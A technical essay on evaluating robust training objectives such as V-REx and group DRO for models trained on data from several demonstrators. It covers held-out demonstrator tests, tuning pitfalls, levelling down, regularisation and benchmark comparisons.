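A variance penalty almost automatically makes the training risks more alike, so a lower variance is not evidence that the safeguard worked. The evidence has to come from demonstrators whose data was not used in training or tuning, and ultimately from how well the trained policy performs.

### The acceptance test

The designer should write down these steps before training, together with the smallest gain that would justify a robust objective:

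1. Split the data by demonstrator, not by record. A split by record only tests whether the model can predict familiar people.
2. Choose β on one set of held-out demonstrators and report results on another.
3. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and report both the average risk and the worst demonstrator's risk.
4. Put pooled training through the same steps, with the same number of tuning runs and the same compute. Do this again with every demonstrator weighted equally.
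5. Check whether any poorly served demonstrator's loss actually fell.
6. Train a policy with each model and compare the policies on the task.

Six operators are too few for a fixed three-way split, but each can take a turn as the final test. Suppose the designer sets one operator aside and compares four values of β, including zero. For each β, the designer trains five models, each without one of the five remaining operators, and averages the risks on the operators left out. That takes 20 runs. Retraining on all five with the chosen β and with β = 0, using three seeds each, takes six more. Doing this for all six operators takes 156 runs, which is affordable only for small networks. (The weights in V-REx depend on β/M, so a β chosen with four training operators should rise by a quarter when the final model trains on five.)

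Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe this way of tuning and two others. The easiest is to pool validation records from the training groups, but this favours settings that do best on the training mixture. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject tuning on the test group as a way to compare methods, and they consider a method incomplete if it has no rule for choosing its settings.

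If there are only two training groups, the designer learns nothing about β by leaving one out, because the variance between groups is always zero when only one group remains.

The measure used for tuning also affects worst-group accuracy. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods on four image and text benchmarks. Choosing settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered the methods' accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 24 points. Group DRO fell from 80.5% to 65.6%, below the 73.5% that pooled training reached with settings chosen for the worst group. If labels are scarce, they are therefore more useful in the tuning data than in the training data.

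Held-out likelihood is also an imperfect guide to β for an environment model. Clark and colleagues found that likelihood generally kept improving as β rose from 5 to 20, but did not predict the policy's score. Selecting β by likelihood alone would therefore usually mean taking the largest value tried. It is safer to use likelihood to shortlist values and then choose among them using the policy trials.

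The worst result tends to overstate the true worst risk because it is the maximum of several noisy estimates. If six demonstrators all have a true risk of 0.40, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the highest of the six estimates will average 0.46. The worst-off group can also change from seed to seed. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, compared ordinary models trained on US census survey data with different seeds, which also changed the sample of people. The worst-off group differed between two such models in 58% of cases. The designer should therefore report every demonstrator's risk for every seed, not just the maximum.

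### Comparison with simpler methods

A badly tuned baseline can make a robust objective look far better than it is. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO beat pooled training by about 28 points on the worst group in the bird photographs. Idrissi and colleagues used the same type of network and tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, and group DRO led by less than 2 points (87.1% against 85.5%). Differences in tuning probably explain most of the change.

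Simple rebalancing did almost as well as group DRO across their benchmarks. The last column of this table is calculated from their results and leaves out MultiNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, four benchmarks | Without MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 73.5% | 75.5% |
| Sampling every group equally often | 78.4% | 81.3% |
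| Discarding records until groups are equal in size | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 81.3% |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI, and discarding records made training seven times faster. Rebalancing has less imbalance to correct in the Square data, where the slowest operators have only twice as many records as the fastest, and cutting every operator to the same number of records would discard 31% of the data. But rebalancing is easy to try, and a variance penalty is worth its extra setting only if it performs better than rebalancing.

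### Testing the policy

In behaviour cloning, as with DIMORL's environment models, better predictions do not always produce a better policy. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) cloned an expert navigating a four-room grid, using data in which some rooms appeared too often or too rarely. One robust objective concentrated on the states the clone handled worst. In the four tests that changed the mix of rooms, this objective cut the clone's wrong actions by 6% to 15% but changed its score by less than half a point.

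DrilDICE considers only mixtures of states that some policy could produce by acting in the environment. In one test it chose the wrong action more often than the other robust objective (8.3% against 7.9%) but scored higher (95.0 against 90.8), presumably because its mistakes came in states where they did less harm.

The designer needs about 290 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 70% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level. Some trials should start from unusual positions, such as with a nut near the edge of the table. Clark and colleagues found that the variance penalty made their models more robust to noisy starting states, a benefit that trials from standard positions would not reveal. Where no trials are possible, as with patients, the designer can claim only that the model predicts better.

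### Levelling down

Two risks can become equal because the higher one falls or because the lower one rises, and the variance shrinks either way. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term *levelling down* for closing a gap by making better-served groups worse off. They are concerned with cases where this does not help the other groups. Here are invented risks on unseen trajectories for the four demonstrators in the earlier table of losses.

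| Demonstrator | Pooled model | Levelled-down model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Variance | 0.0192 | 0.0003 | 0.0116 |

The levelled-down model has by far the lowest variance, although it is worse than the pooled model for everyone. If these were training risks, V-REx would rank it above the improved model once β exceeded about 73. Levelling down raises the worst risk from 0.40 to 0.46, so the designer can detect it there. But D's noise keeps the worst risk at 0.40 in the improved model, so the designer has to look at C's loss, or at excess loss, to see that someone benefited.

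Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested a range of fairness methods on photographs of faces and found levelling down in practice. The existing methods narrowed the gaps between groups but lowered accuracy for every group, including the worst-off. The researchers recommend judging a model by the error of its worst group on new data. They also generated synthetic photographs for whichever group was doing worst. In one experiment, this avoided levelling down because it raised worst-group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%, although average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

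Levelling down also happens outside the laboratory. Under a legal settlement, Meta introduced a system to even out who sees certain advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the measured variance but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. In simulations of a similar platform, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that holding the total number of advertisements fixed prevented levelling down.

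The equivalent for an environment model is a limit on how far the average held-out risk may rise. Tomar's audit suggests that even a crude limit would catch the worst cases. One method lost 13.3 points of accuracy in both the whole population and the worst-off group, and only 1.7% of its apparent successes came within one point of the ordinary model's accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues would instead require a minimum performance level for every group. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) points out that such minimums rule out certain harms but do not show whether the gap can still narrow, or what would be lost by narrowing it.

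*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* treats equal risks as a means of doing well on new groups, whereas in fairness they are the goal. Higher losses on the training demonstrators are therefore acceptable if losses on held-out demonstrators fall, as they did in the Colored MNIST experiment. If both rise, the penalty has only made the model worse.

### Why group DRO may change nothing in a large model

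Group DRO trades one group's training loss against another's. A network large enough to fit every training record has almost no training loss on any group, so it is close to optimal for both pooled training and group DRO. It can still fail on new data from a small group, because it may have memorised that group's few records.

Sagawa and colleagues needed strong *regularisation*, meaning restrictions that stop a network from fitting its training data perfectly. They used either early stopping or a penalty on large weights at 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual strength. The table gives worst-group test accuracy on the bird photographs and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The task on CelebA is to recognise blond hair, and few of the portraits show blond men.

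| Training | Birds, pooled | Birds, group DRO | CelebA, pooled | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation alone made pooled training worse for the rare groups. A network that cannot fit every record fits some badly, and under pooled training those are mostly from the rare groups. Group DRO prevents this, but it helps only when the network cannot fit all the records.

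Even then, the smallest group of bird photographs had a 15-point gap between training and test accuracy, compared with 1 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n records. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 photographs and 0.03 to that of a group of 3,498. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%. If n counts demonstrations, the correction would have no effect on the Square data, because every operator supplied 50 and would get the same addition.

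*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analyzes a simplified model of a large network, in which ordinary training learns the features of common classes about √R times sooner than those of rare ones, where R is the ratio of their sizes. Reweighting makes the network learn both at the same speed, but the end result is the same as with ordinary training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also trained a small network on four kinds of digit, two of them with ten times as many examples as the others. Without reweighting, the network began to tell the two rare digits apart only at step 183, whereas with reweighting it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. The paper studies fixed loss weights, but *Contextures* (2025) treats fixed weights and group DRO as members of one family, so the findings probably carry over to group DRO.

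A designer can check whether the safeguard worked by comparing each group's training and held-out risks. If every group's training risk is close to the lowest achievable but the held-out risks differ, a penalty on the training risks can do little to reduce the difference. The designer can instead stop training earlier, regularise more strongly, or set the group weights using trajectories kept out of training. Zietlow and colleagues took this last approach, using separate data to decide which group needed more examples.

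Recent studies support group DRO only with qualifications. Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, trained four Llama language models to label messages between patients and clinicians. Standard group DRO lowered the scores of the three smaller models by an average of almost 2 points. Their version of group DRO improved the scores of all four. It smooths each group's loss over time, gives extra weight only to groups that stay difficult, and never reduces the weight of easy ones. In a further test, stronger regularisation lowered the loss of all nine groups and narrowed their range from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29, so the groups became more equal without levelling down. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found fairly steady gains from group DRO, but larger average gains from methods that first identify the shortcut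 a network relies on. On one dataset, group DRO also reduced accuracy for the majority groups.

### The warning from DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a set of seven image benchmarks, to compare methods for handling new groups under equal conditions. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test group, and repeated the whole study, including this search, three times. After training 45,900 networks, they found that no method reliably beat well-tuned pooled training. Krueger and colleagues then ran V-REx on four of the benchmarks, choosing settings on the training groups.

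| Benchmark | Pooled training | V-REx |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.4% ± 0.3 | 77.9% ± 0.5 |
| PACS | 85.7% ± 0.5 | 85.8% ± 0.6 |
| OfficeHome | 67.5% ± 0.5 | 66.7% ± 0.5 |
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% ± 0.1 | 52.1% ± 0.1 |

The differences are within the margin of error. V-REx's large advantage on Colored MNIST disappeared because networks that use colour score better on validation data from the training groups. These are image classification tasks with few training groups, so they don't prove that the penalty is useless for environment models. They do show that a designer should expect no gain until one appears in a fair test.

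Later benchmarks have changed this picture only a little. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% for pooled training, 85.5% for Fishr, and 86.4% for SAGM. Fishr matches the variance of gradients across groups, while SAGM also looks for solutions that still work after small changes to the network. But Fishr's score is slightly below what pooled training scored in 2020, so the choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of method. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) also reports that Fishr beats pooled training on the harder datasets, but it chose settings using data from the test group.

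Gains can also depend on how much of the network is trained. The method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) beat the alternatives by 2 to 4 points when most of the network was frozen. In a test where the whole network was trained, it scored 95.0% and pooled training scored 95.1%, although pooled training's high score left little room for improvement.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison for models that combine inputs such as video and sound, training 7,402 networks. The best specialised method beat pooled training by 8 points at diagnosing motor faults but by only 1 at judging sentiment. The method that did best on average at recognising kitchen activities did worse than pooled training at diagnosing motor faults. Combining several models may be the most dependable improvement. *High-Rate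 Mixout* (2025) reports that this outperforms pooled training, though it requires training every model. MOPO already uses an ensemble, so a fair comparison would give the pooled version as many models as the robust one.

### Limits that tuning cannot remove

The usual sign of having too few demonstrators is that the best β changes when the designer leaves out a different person. With six operators, the 95% confidence interval for the true spread of risks runs from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the measured standard deviation, if the risks are normally distributed. Even if the model predicts all six acceptably when each is left out, a seventh from the same population has about a one in seven chance of being harder to predict than any of them. It would take 19 operators to reduce that to one in 20. Recruiting more people therefore helps more than collecting extra demonstrations from the same ones.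 Until more people are recruited, equal weights or a small β are safer than a strong penalty.

Identity labels can be missing or wrong because operators share logins and names go missing from logs. If a classifier trained to recognise demonstrators confidently assigns whole trajectories to someone other than the person named, the labels are worth checking. Wrong labels make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose two demonstrators with equally many records have risks of 0.2 and 0.6, and 20% of each one's records carry the other's name. The measured risks are then 0.28 and 0.52. Their variance is 36% of its true value, so a penalty on that variance is about a third as strong as the designer intended.

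Partial labels are still useful. In Tomar's audit, hiding some or all of the labels changed the recommended method in 37% of comparisons, less often than rerunning the audit with complete labels and a new seed, which changed it in 54%. With no labels, some methods became the same as pooled training.

Other methods need no group labels for training. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, then trains a second on data that repeats the first one's mistakes many times. In Idrissi and colleagues' tests, it averaged 74.1% on the worst group, only slightly above the 73.5% of pooled training. *ProME* (2026), a newer method of this kind, still needs some labels because it fits a group-balanced classifier to choose between candidate models. Labelling a few dozen trajectories for tuning therefore makes sense, even if labelling the whole dataset is impractical. Methods that identify difficult records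 can also give extra weight to noise.

When each operator is a single group, the group's average loss can hide a rare situation in which the model performs badly. If the loss is 0.10 on 95% of steps and 1.50 on the 5% that follow a dropped nut, the average is only 0.17. Plotting the loss by stage of the task reveals the problem, and the designer can then make "after a drop" a separate group. However, finer groups have fewer records, so their risk estimates are noisier.

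The mix of situations within a group can also change after training. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the smallest group, worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most existing methods, since group DRO assumes that each group stays as it was in training. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) allows for some change within each group. On an income-prediction task, its method had a worst-group accuracy of 61%, compared with 56% for group DRO and 8% for pooled training, though the gain over group DRO is about as large as the variation between runs.

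No test on existing data can rule out that new demonstrators will be unlike any in training, but leaving several similar demonstrators out of training together gives a rough idea of how much performance would suffer. Dong and colleagues found that every method they tested got much worse when inputs were corrupted or a sensor was missing, so robustness to familiar groups may not extend to other kinds of change.

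An environment model's errors are visible as soon as the next state arrives, so the designer can measure its loss on a newcomer's first few trajectories and compare it with the worst loss in the acceptance test. If the new loss is higher, the designer should stop relying on the model in those situations, collect data there, retrain the model, and repeat the acceptance test.
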